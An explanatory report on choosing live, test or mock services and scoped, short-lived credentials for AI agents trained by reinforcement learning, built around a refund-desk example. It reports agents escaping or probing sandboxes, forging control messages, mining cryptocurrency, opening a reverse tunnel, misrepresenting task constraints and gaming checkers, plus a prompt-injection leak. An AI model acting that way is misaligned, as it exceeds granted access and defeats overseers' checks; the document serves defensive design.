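# Scoped, short-lived and dummy credentials for AI agents in reinforcement learning tasks

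## What task credentials are and why training strains them

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a request to a website. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many useful tasks involve services that require a login, so whoever builds the task must supply one. A task credential is any key, token, password or account given to an agent so that it can do a training task. The task's builder decides which service the credential gives access to, what it permits there, how long it works and where the secret is stored.

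### A refund task

A company might train an agent for its billing desk. When a customer complains that the company charged her twice, the agent must find the duplicate payment in a database, refund it through a payments API and close the support ticket. It needs three credentials: a database login, a payments API key and a ticket system account.

Refunds make a good test case because they are common and hard to reverse. Stripe, a payments company, lists "duplicate" as a standard refund reason. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a business can issue several refunds against one charge, up to the original amount. That limit applies to each charge separately, so if a customer is charged twice, an agent can refund both payments and leave the customer with free goods without exceeding it. The company may also be unable to reverse the mistake, because the request described in Stripe's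 *Cancel a refund* returns an error when a refund can no longer be cancelled.

The training run has 20,000 such tasks, each with its own customer and ticket. The agent attempts each task 16 times. One attempt, from first action to score, is called a rollout, so the run has 320,000 rollouts. At 5,000 rollouts an hour, it takes 64 hours.

These proportions are realistic. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the support desk of a fictional computer-parts shop, also with 16 rollouts per task. Their agent had 23 tools, including ones to search orders, update tickets and process returns.

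### From rollout to update

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's training platform, divides the training loop into three stages (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

During the rollout, the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. It reads the ticket and writes a database query. The surrounding program runs the query and returns the result, which the agent reads before writing its next action. Each such request is a tool call. In the reward stage, a checker scores the finished rollout. For the refund task, it might give 1 if the right payment was refunded and the ticket is closed, and 0 otherwise. The update stage then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the next rollouts use the changed model.

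A score means little by itself, since some tasks are easier than others. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore compares rollouts of the same task. As *SAPO* (2026) explains, it subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $N$ is the size of the group. The advantage, $A_i$, sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages that rollout. Suppose 4 of the 16 refund attempts succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

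The algorithm applies that one number to the whole rollout. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a coarse signal because it does not separate the steps that led to success from those that did not. If a successful agent browsed other customers' records before issuing the refund, the browsing receives the same +1.73 as the refund.

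The comparison also requires all 16 rollouts to start from the same state. If they shared one payments account, the first to refund the duplicate charge would leave nothing for the others to refund. Mehta and colleagues gave each rollout its own container with its own orders and tickets. A login that fails partway through also distorts the comparison, because the agent scores 0 for a fault it didn't cause. Huang and colleagues warn that service outages corrupt the reward signal in the same way.

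### Keys, tokens, roles and accounts

Before a service honours a request, it checks who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and authorisation as granting access to certain information.

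An API key is a long secret string that a service issues to a customer's software. The software sends the key with each request, and the service looks up whose it is and what it allows.

Many services use bearer tokens instead. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that any party who holds it can use, with no further proof of identity. Most API keys work the same way. This makes tokens and keys easy to hand over, but also lets anyone who steals them use them. A token also has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, and often a lifetime, the time from issue to automatic expiry. The sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds.

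The error code tells the agent which of the two checks failed. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a server should answer an expired or invalid token with error 401 and a valid token of insufficient scope with error 403. An agent whose payments token has expired gets a 401 and may reasonably ask for a new one, but if it tries to issue a refund with a read-only token, it gets a 403, and a new token with the same scope won't help.

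Databases usually attach permissions to roles. According to *Database Roles*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, a role can act as a single user, a group of users or both, and can grant other roles privileges on its tables. The refund agent's role might be able to read the payments table and nothing else. An account on the ticket system, the most familiar of these credentials, is a named identity with a login, like a human support worker's.

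### Giving the agent only what the task needs

The standard rule for how much these credentials should allow is the principle of least privilege. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage from accident or error rather than from attackers, so the principle suits training well, where most of what goes wrong is error.

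Organisations have seldom applied the principle as strictly as it is worded. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that nobody could issue a human employee new permissions for every task, so enterprises settled for permissions by job role. But an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions on the spot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

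The difficulty is knowing what the task will require. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. But no one can write a policy that allows only this until the user has made the request, and the next request may need a different policy. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, still list how to set least privilege as an open question when an agent's actions are not fully predictable.

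Permissions are easier to choose in training than in deployment because the builder writes the task before the agent sees it, generally knows at least one way to solve it, and can set the permissions in advance. The remaining risk is that the permissions block a legitimate solution the builder did not foresee. If the refund agent sensibly tries to confirm the duplicate by checking the shipping records, but its role hides them, the rollout can fail even though the agent's approach was sound.

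### Where training differs from deployment

Training strains credentials more in almost every other respect. An algorithm that learns by comparison needs the agent to try different things, and some of what it tries is strange. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents scanned ports, forged messages to the sandbox's control program and tried to overwrite the system's command shell, largely in search of leaked answers.

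This undermines an assumption behind office security, that people will rarely use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and observes that excess permission persists because its holders mostly never use it. A clerk may go a whole career without opening the wrong database, but an agent explores across 320,000 rollouts in the refund run, so an action with a probability of one in 10,000 per rollout will occur about 32 times.

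Models also make frequent mistakes. Mehta and colleagues' model passed 25.37% of held-out support tasks before training and 36.76% after one pass through the training tasks. Most of the failures would have been harmless, such as an incomplete answer, but the researchers list incorrect refunds among the failures in their environment. Stronger models will not eliminate the problem, because builders have a reason to keep choosing tasks that the current model often gets wrong. When all 16 rollouts of a task succeed, their scores are equal and give GRPO no training signal.

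Training also uses too many sandboxes for an administrator to create, check and cancel credentials by hand. Even the refund run, at 5,000 rollouts an hour, is too large for that. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with around 160 machines, averages 25 times as many sandboxes an hour. It serves about 3 million on a typical day, with some 380,000 running at once at the peak, and a single job may request up to 32,000. In a week's sample, the median container lasted 17.4 minutes and the longest-lived 1% lasted more than three hours.

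People also can't watch agents during training, and there is usually no permission prompt for anyone to accept. In deployment, a person is often nearby. Mehta and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a human intervened. This supervision can be cursory, however. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts.

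Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers used to train ROME, an open-source agent model. Nothing in the training curves had alerted the team, who first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, according to their report, *Let It Flow* (2025). They realized that their own agent had started the traffic only when they matched the firewall's timestamps to the training records. The agent had probed the internal network and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though no task had asked for either.

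Finally, training changes how often an agent misuses credentials, while after deployment the rate stays roughly constant. If misuse raises the score, the update makes it more frequent in later rollouts.

### Three kinds of harm

An agent can do damage through an action it is permitted to take. The refund agent must be able to issue refunds, so it can issue wrong ones. If it refunds the wrong payment in just 1% of rollouts, the run produces 3,200 wrong refunds, at 50 an hour, and all of them pass authentication and authorisation. *Tmax* (2026) describes a comparable accident in a test of an agent after reinforcement learning. While trying to extract invoice figures from a set of documents, the agent deleted the originals by mistake, put placeholder files in their place and filled in the results by hand. It scored 0. A low score discourages the behaviour but does not restore what was lost,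 so the harm depends on whether the files, or the money, were real. Narrower permissions can reduce this harm but cannot remove it while the task needs the dangerous action, which is why the choice between a real and an imitation service is important.

**Excess authority** is permission that an agent holds or uses beyond what its task needs. It can occur in a rollout that is otherwise correct. Tu and Tu measure it by giving each task a "sufficient-authority envelope", which sets a limit on each of six dimensions: writing data, executing code, reaching outside the environment, touching secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. They record the highest level the agent reached on each dimension and subtract the task's limit; anything above zero is excess. An attempt counts even if a guard blocked it. Before training, their small model completed the task but exceeded the task's envelope in 4.56%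 of episodes.

Larger models also use more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been enough. In the refund task, an agent might find that its database role can write as well as read, and mark the payment as refunded without calling the payments API. A checker that inspects only the database would give the agent a full score.

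A secret can leave the sandbox even if the agent never misuses it. An agent may print its token while debugging a failed request, and the token is then stored with the rest of the output. DeepSeek's platform records command output so that researchers can fetch it later, and Mehta and colleagues' system writes finished rollouts to a data buffer. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are very likely to log them. A secret can also leave directly over the network. ROME's agent opened a reverse tunnel, which is an outbound connection that lets an outside machine reach back into the sandbox.

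There is little published evidence of such leaks during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another large training run, describes agents probing the platform in 25 environments. It also describes internal service names visible in environment variables, where programs commonly keep their keys, but it records no case of an agent obtaining credentials. There are clearer examples from deployed agents. Christodorescu and colleagues include leaks of secrets from the coding agent Devin among their 11 case studies of attacks.

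Unlike the other harms, a leak outlasts the rollout. Deleting the sandbox stops the agent, but a bearer token works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone revokes it. If a payments key with no expiry date leaks in the first hour of the refund run, whoever holds it can still issue refunds after hour 64, when every sandbox is gone.

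## Choosing between a live account, a test tenant and a mock service

The builder first decides which service the credential gives access to. Permissions and expiry dates limit the damage an agent can do on a real service, but a leaked key to a mock payments service is worthless however long it lasts.

### Listing what the task reads and writes

The decision starts with a list of every read and write that a rollout needs. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes four yes-or-no labels that can help with this list. They record whether a tool only reads, makes destructive changes, can safely repeat a call, and deals with outside parties. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four, which is a sensible default for task builders too. The labels don't restrict what a tool can do, so a tool labelled read-only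 can still delete files.

They also don't show whether an action can be undone, which matters for the refund task. In this vocabulary "destructive" is the opposite of "additive", and a refund only adds a record, so it would pass as harmless even though the company may never get the money back. The builder should therefore check separately whether the company can undo each action and whom it affects.

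| Action | Can the company undo it? | Whom does it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Nothing to undo | No one, though the text enters the training records |
| Look up the customer's payments | Nothing to undo | No one, with the same caution |
| Issue the refund | Not reliably | The customer and her bank |
| Close the ticket | Yes, by reopening it | The customer, if closing it sends an email |

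One call can trigger several writes. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk built at Uber, with separate tools for looking things up and for taking action. Its refund tool also updates the order's status and logs the action on the ticket. Its security tool locks an account, cancels all the customer's pending orders and creates an audit trail. An agent that called the security tool by mistake on a live account would cancel a real person's orders, so the list should include each call's effects as well as the call itself.

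The builder then identifies the skill the agent should learn and picks the least dangerous service that still lets the agent practice it. The refund agent must learn to tell a duplicate charge from a second purchase, refund the right charge and close the ticket, none of which requires moving real money. An agent that answers questions about this week's news needs the live web, but only to read it.

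### Five options

The builder has five options: the two kinds of live access, a test tenant, a mock back end, and a language model that makes up the replies. A test tenant is a separate account on the real service that holds only invented data. A mock back end is a program that imitates the service without connecting to it.

| Service | Fidelity | Worst outcome | Cost | Repeatability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
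| Live account with writes | Highest | Lost money and harm to real customers | Fees plus damage | Poor: each write changes what the next rollout finds | Provider's rate limits |
| Live account, read-only | Highest for reads; no practice at writing | Private data leaks | Fees | Fair: the data keep changing | Provider's rate limits |
| Test tenant | Real interface, invented data | Messages to real people, if the tenant can send them | Setup and upkeep | Good, if the builder can reset it | Provider's rate limits |
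| Mock back end with stored state | As good as its code | The agent learns the mock's bugs | Building it, then little | Near exact, from a saved copy | Fast |
| Improvised responses | Plausible replies, unreliable records | The agent learns from false results | Little to build, but a model call per action | Poor, unless it stores its answers | Slower |

Even if writing to a live account were safe, the task would be impractical to repeat. Each rollout needs its own duplicate charge that hasn't been refunded, so the builder would have to create 320,000 real duplicate charges.

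Live access is more practical when an agent only reads. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose final training used the real web. Its tools searched, opened pages, parsed files and ran Python, but none placed an order or moved money. The team still had to add a control layer that limited request rates, retried failed calls, switched to a backup search service and reused stored results, so some of the responses the agent received were recorded rather than live.

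Test tenants run the provider's own code, so they return its real errors and enforce its real rules. But a provider may limit calls on a test account to a rate too slow for training. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.5 agent steps per task in its own environments. At that average, if each step is one call, the refund run would send about 12 calls a second for 64 hours.

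A mock back end avoids that limit. The usual objection was the labour of building one. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) observed that developers used such environments more for evaluation than for training, because a reliable one took substantial manual effort. Wang and colleagues automated the work with a pipeline in which a language model wrote 1,000 small services, each a program with its own database, for about $57 in model fees per hundred. Each training step launched 1,024 separate copies.

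In a sample of 100 of the services, one AI judge found bugs in 74% and another in 83%. They estimated that the bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks, respectively. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, and the error rate during training stayed around 4%. A builder who writes one payments mock carefully should be able to do better, but shouldn't assume it is correct just because it runs.

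Having a language model improvise the service's responses takes even less building. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-built environments are heavy and brittle, and that a language model can supply realistic feedback without access to the real API or its data.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how well seven models could simulate a service. They gave each model the service's current records, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes to the records. The models got the records right at least 99% of the time when nothing should change, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should. When a call required five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

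The test required an exact match even on details such as clock times, and the models ran without extended reasoning. But on calls that required three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the records wrong, so the reply didn't reveal the error. In the refund task, the agent would read that its refund had succeeded while the stored records showed something else, and a checker that inspects the records would fail a correct rollout.

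A simulator that improvises can also answer the same call differently each time. If it invents a duplicate charge in one rollout and no duplicate in the next, the resulting difference in score has nothing to do with the agent. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, warn that this can even reverse the direction of an update. Their remedy is to keep a list for each task of every call so far and the answer it received. With 16 rollouts of ten calls each, the list has at most 160 entries, short enough to include in the simulator's prompt. The list suits calls that read data much better than calls that change it, because applied literally it would return the same payment record before and after a refund.

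### What mistakes would cost on a live account

The expected damage from a run is the number of rollouts $N$, times the share $p$ that make a damaging write, times the average loss $c$ from each:

$$E = N \times p \times c$$

If 0.1% of the refund run's 320,000 rollouts make a damaging write, that is 320 damaging writes. At an assumed $200 each, for money the company can't recover and staff time to sort out the account, they would cost $64,000. The run is large but plausible. Wang and colleagues' training used 1,024 rollouts a step for up to 96 steps, or up to about 98,000 rollouts, which would cost nearly $20,000 under the same assumptions. On a mock service, the 320 mistakes would use only computing time, and the agent could still learn from them.

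The obvious reply is to run a pilot. Suppose 3,000 rollouts, a little over half an hour's work, produce no damaging write at all. If each rollout independently does damage with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ rollouts are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

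By the rule of three, the upper bound on the true rate after 3,000 clean rollouts is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, the same rate that costs $64,000. A true rate half as high would still cost $32,000, and the pilot would come back clean about 22% of the time.

A longer pilot lowers the bound on expected damaging writes only slowly. After $n$ clean pilot rollouts, the bound for a full run of $N$ rollouts is $3N/n$, so bringing it down to one would take 960,000 clean rollouts, three times as many as the full run.

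Even this calculation is optimistic in some respects, because rare, severe losses are hard to see in an average. Suppose that once in a million rollouts the agent writes a loop that refunds every payment in the account, costing $5 million. The pilot would almost certainly not include such an event, but the full run has a 27% chance of at least one, and the possibility adds $1.6 million to the expected damage. For live writes, the largest loss a credential could allow in one rollout is a better guide than the average loss.

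The rollouts aren't independent either. At 16 rollouts per task, a pilot of 3,000 covers only about 188 tickets. If damage depends on the ticket, for example because some customers have an unusual billing history, all 16 attempts may go wrong together. In the extreme case, the pilot amounts to 188 trials, and the upper bound rises to 1.6%, or about 5,100 damaging writes, at a cost of roughly $1 million.

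The pilot also doesn't test the agent that will do most of the run, because training keeps changing it. Arora and colleagues report that when rewards depended only on the outcome, agents misrepresented the task's constraints in about 40% of the episodes that training reinforced. If the rate of damaging writes rose steadily from 0.1% to 2% over the refund run, it would average 1.05%, which means 3,360 damaging writes at a cost of $672,000. Training could also lower the rate, if the checker catches the damage and scores it 0, but a pilot can't establish which will happen.

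### The case for live services and the case for simulated ones

Those who favour live services argue that imitations leave out what makes real work hard. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing orders and applying for jobs, across 144 real websites. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%, far below its scores on established benchmarks, most of which use controlled copies of websites.

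Records from live services contain details and oddities that a mock's author might not think to include. One agent declared a food order correct, but its checkout request lacked a required cart number. A mock that didn't check for that field would have accepted the order. Live interfaces also change without notice. The Tongyi report calls the real environment the ultimate proving ground because its data match what the agent will meet in use.

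The comparison offers only limited support for live training, because *ClawBench* is a test and its low scores don't show that live practice would raise them more than a better imitation would. Some of its difficulty also doesn't apply to many agents. In a sample of 26 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most common obstacle was a bot-blocking system, which a refund agent with its own API key should rarely meet.

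Advocates of simulation argue that training needs many attempts from an identical starting point, at low cost and without harming anyone. *ParaAgent* (2026) rejects live APIs as impractical because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. Even the Tongyi team, who ended up using the live web, first tested their methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia. They found it nearly impossible to tell a weak agent from a faulty service when an outside API failed or answered inconsistently.

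A simulator can also produce failures that a live service might produce too rarely for an agent to learn from. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used instructions to make a language-model simulator produce intermittent API errors, batch operations that failed halfway and results that required several follow-up requests. It also trained a search agent entirely on invented facts, so that the agent could not answer from memory. On real search tasks, this agent scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. A later section discusses how well such gains carry over.

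Separating reads from writes narrows the disagreement considerably. Real data are most valuable for reads, where a mistake does little harm, and simulation is most valuable for writes. The remaining difficulty is reproducing how real services respond to a bad write, such as a second refund on the same payment. A test tenant can supply those responses without moving money. For the refund agent, then, most of the 320,000 rollouts should use a mock back end, with a smaller number on a test tenant to expose places where the mock is wrong.

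### Mixed designs

Some designs combine real and simulated parts in a single rollout. Zhang and colleagues let agents use live websites and block only the last step. For each task, a person first completes it and identifies the request that would commit it, such as the one that places an order. During the agent's attempt, software monitors outgoing traffic, records that request and stops it before it reaches the server.

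Every request before the blocked one goes through, including those that could change something. The researchers audited 177,687 such requests and found that nearly all were for advertising, tracking, security checks or only reading data. Only 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and on inspection none of these had committed an irreversible action. This safety depends on careful task selection. The researchers excluded tasks with irreversible intermediate steps and tasks whose effects they couldn't contain by blocking one request.

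The blocker caught the final request in all 153 human test runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 2%, even if agents behave as people do. That may be tolerable for a test of 1,224 attempts, only 111 of which triggered the blocker, but much less so for 320,000 rollouts by an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching the final step.

Blocking a request also prevents the agent from receiving a confirmation. This matters little when the request is the last step of the task, but the refund agent must issue the refund and then close the ticket. If the refund request gets no response, a careful agent will retry or report a fault, and the checker may penalize it for doing so.

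The builder can instead send reads to the live service and writes to a simulated one, which replies as if each write had worked. The two services can then contradict each other. For example, the agent issues a refund and the simulated service confirms it, but when the agent looks up the payment, the live database still lists it as paid. The agent could reasonably respond by issuing a second refund. Over many rollouts, it may learn to repeat refunds or to stop checking its work, and both are bad habits to take into deployment.

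The usual fix is an overlay, a private record of the rollout's simulated writes that the system applies to every later read. The overlay must also cover indirect effects, so a simulated refund should change the account balance, the customer's payment history and the results of any search for unrefunded charges. Each rule added for these effects brings the overlay closer to a complete mock back end.

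An overlay also can't stop the live data from changing. An employee might refund the same customer between the third rollout and the ninth, so the agent would face a different task in the ninth. Reading from a frozen copy solves this, but the copy still contains real customers' details and needs the same protection as the original.

Some contradictions between a service's reply and its actual state are worth keeping, because real networks produce them too. *WAREX* (2025) places a relay between an agent and an unmodified website that adds delays, error messages and pop-ups to the site's replies. If the relay replaces the reply to a write with an error, the agent sees a failure although the write has gone through. On a mock or a test tenant, the agent can safely learn to check whether a refund exists before issuing it again. Stripe's refund limit would stop a repeated full refund of one charge,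 but might let a repeated partial refund through.

Builders can also mix services over time. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent tries out plans in a simulation that tracks the estimated state of the task, then carries out a successful plan with real tools. This keeps failed attempts away from the real service, but the safety of the final attempt depends on the simulation's accuracy. The Tongyi team instead experimented offline and did the final training on the live web, so the agent never had to reconcile two versions of the same record within a rollout. The refund agent could similarly finish training on a test tenant, which applies the real service's rules but can't pay anyone.

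## Limiting what each credential permits

After picking a mock back end or a test tenant, the builder decides what the agent's credentials permit there. These limits matter even when no money can move, because the agent practises with whatever permissions it has and rollouts that can write to the same place can interfere with each other.

### Deriving a scope from correct solutions

Least privilege requires a list of the actions a task needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that fulfils a user's request. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. A task builder can find most of these actions by solving the task first.

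The builder, or preferably several people, should solve the task in several ways with a broad key while the service logs every call. For ordinary software, Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends a similar method of going through the log of successful requests, setting each resource to none, read or write, running the software again, then adding permissions for whatever failed and removing any that went unused. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a tool that automates part of this by reading activity logs and drafting a policy from the permissions an identity used in a chosen period, according to its *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*. The draft needs finishing by hand because the tool identifies individual actions only for some services, as AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* explains.

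Logs record what someone used, which may be more than the task required. For example, an agent may look through other customers' records while completing a task successfully, and a scope copied from that rollout would permit the same browsing from then on. Someone therefore has to read each recorded solution and remove the calls that the task didn't require.

The starting scope is the union of the calls that remain. A union of only a few solutions will have gaps. If a share $r$ of all valid solutions uses a certain call, the chance that $n$ independent solutions all miss it is

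$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-r)^n$$

If one in ten valid solutions uses a particular call, the chance that no recorded solution includes it is 59% with five recorded solutions and 12% with twenty. The refund tasks all have the same structure, so the builder can easily reach twenty by pooling solutions from different tickets.

Next, the builder turns each call into a named action on a named resource. A logged request to refund $40 on a particular charge might become "refund charges in this rollout's account". It is hard to decide how much detail to keep, but a workable rule is to keep details given in the task statement and generalise those the agent has to work out. For example, the scope may name the customer's ticket if the ticket is named in the instructions, but it must not single out the charge to refund, because that is the answer.

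The builder then adds harmless alternatives, mostly reads that a sensible person might try. For the refund task, these include reading the shipping records, the customer's past refunds and the company's refund policy. The builder should add an extra write only if the checker would accept its result.

Having a model read the task and guess the scope would be quicker, but the guesses are more useful as a check on a scope that the builder has already derived from solutions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested such guesses on 100 office tasks with 15 possible permissions. A small classifier trained to guess the scope granted an unneeded permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a needed one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted an unneeded permission in 42% and withheld a needed one in 11%. Withholding a needed permission in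 21% of the 20,000 refund tasks would make 4,200 of them impossible.

### Too little permission and too much

If a credential permits only the correct action, the agent can find that action by trial and error. Suppose a customer has three recent charges and the payments key can refund only the duplicate. The agent can try each charge until a refund succeeds, getting at most two 403 errors, and earn full marks without comparing the charges. Error messages from real services can make this easier. Stripe's, for example, explains which permission a key lacks. In deployment, where the key can refund any charge, an agent with this habit would refund whichever charge it tried first.

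A narrow scope also penalises sound work, such as trying to check shipping records that the database role hides. GRPO treats the resulting failure like a careless one, so the update discourages the agent from checking. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a much stricter restriction, a monitor that blocks any call inconsistent with recorded legitimate runs. That may suit a deployed agent with fixed duties, but training is supposed to find solutions that nobody has recorded.

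Credentials more often grant too much permission than too little. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permission than they needed. It also gives the example of an agent that must summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools in that repository, but an older type of access token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository caused such an agent to publish its user's private code. A token with read access to only that repository would have prevented this.

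*Empirical Evaluation* also estimated how much task-level scopes help. It weighted each permission by risk and compared the total with that of an agent that had every permission. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts wrongly withheld permissions as exposure removed.

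### Scopes for the refund agent

The refund agent's three credentials might look like this, with invented figures for the caps:

| Credential | Permits | Refuses | Cap per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database role | Reading customers, payments and shipping | All writes; all other tables | 500 rows |
| Payments key | Reading and refunding charges | Payouts, transfers, account settings | Two refunds of up to $90 each |
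| Ticket token | Reading, answering and closing tickets in one project | Other projects; deleting tickets | 20 writes |

Making the database role read-only stops the agent from marking a payment as refunded without calling the payments API. PostgreSQL can also restrict a role to certain rows. If the database holds real people's data, the builder should use this to hide every customer except the one who complained. If the data is invented, it's better to leave other customers visible, including one with a similar name, so that the agent has to find the right person.

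How narrowly a payments key can be limited depends on how the provider groups its permissions. Stripe's *API permissions reference* places reading, updating and cancelling refunds under the permissions for charges. Violet's *Stripe Scopes*, from a company whose software issues refunds through Stripe, confirms that processing a refund requires write permission on charges. Payouts, which send the business's balance to its bank, and transfers to connected accounts have separate permissions, so a key can refund customers without being able to make payouts or transfers.

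The Stripe write permission that lets the agent issue refunds also lets it capture a charge, which means collecting a payment that the customer's bank has only authorised. A mock could separate the two actions, but the agent would then train with a permission that Stripe doesn't offer. The builder might do better to copy Stripe's grouping and have the checker fail any rollout that captures a charge.

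Ideally, the ticket token would follow the narrow policy that Christodorescu and colleagues describe for GitLab, which allows access to only one issue and its comment box. If the ticket system can limit a token only to a project, the builder can give each rollout its own project containing the customer's ticket and a few others. The agent can then still close the wrong ticket, but it can't touch another rollout's tickets.

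Credentials that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* adopts Meta's rule that an agent should never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. On a live account, the refund agent would have all three: customers' messages, their payment records and the power to refund. Revoking the database role before granting the payments key wouldn't help, because the agent would still have the records in its context. Using invented data removes the sensitive element, which is another reason to train on a test tenant or a mock.

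### Capping amounts, rows and requests

Designers can also use recorded solutions to set the caps. If the longest correct solution reads 120 rows, a cap of 500 leaves room for a less efficient one and still stops an agent from copying the whole customer table. A cap on requests per minute can keep a loop from overloading the service.

Caps on amounts can reveal the answer, just as scopes can. If the duplicate charge is $40 and the key's limit is also $40, the agent can rule out every larger charge. The table therefore sets the cap at the customer's largest charge, $90. The key allows two refunds so that an agent that would refund both payments can make that mistake and score 0. On a live account, these caps would limit the loss from one rollout to $180. Without them, the loop that refunds every payment in the account could cost $5 million.

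Many services can't write such caps into a key. Each permission on a restricted Stripe key, for example, can only be set to none, read or write. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes separate rules that can hold a refund above a certain amount, or a burst of requests, until a person approves. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a business can also tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, which applies default approval rules to its refunds and payouts. These rules make sense for a live business, but no reviewer could keep up with 5,000 rollouts an hour. Training needs a program that refuses such requests outright, either in the mock's code or in a relay between the agent and the test tenant.

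That program must keep its count outside the sandbox. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that retries, delegates or resumes after a crash can repeat an approved action, using a new single-use token each time. Every token is valid, so only a lasting count kept by the issuer reveals the repetition. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's training jobs are regularly interrupted when other jobs take their processors. An earlier version of the system recovered by replaying its command log, and it reused the recorded results of completed commands to avoid repeating their effects. Without that precaution, an interrupted refund rollout could have paid the customer twice.

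### What a scope can't express

Even with all these limits, the agent can refund the wrong customer. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to the difference between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Ordinary scopes grant operators without restricting the amount or recipient, so when the researchers changed these details in an agent's calls, every altered call was still within its scope.

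Finer scopes don't solve this, because the number of possible permissions multiplies with every amount and recipient, and some values, such as a quarter of an account's balance, are unknown until the task is under way. Caps don't solve it either, because a $500 limit still allows an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allow a permission to specify the exact amount and recipient, but each call then needs its own permission.

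Sharma and colleagues propose that each service should read the user's task and work out which calls to expect. Services also sign the values they return, so that an agent can't alter a balance while passing it between banks. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls. But the system relies on the task being unambiguous. A customer who writes "you charged me twice" hasn't identified the duplicate charge, so the agent has to find it.

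The builder of a training task knows the correct refund and could restrict the key to that exact refund, but this would reveal the answer to the agent. It is better to let the key permit a wrong refund and have the checker score it 0.

### A separate identity for each rollout

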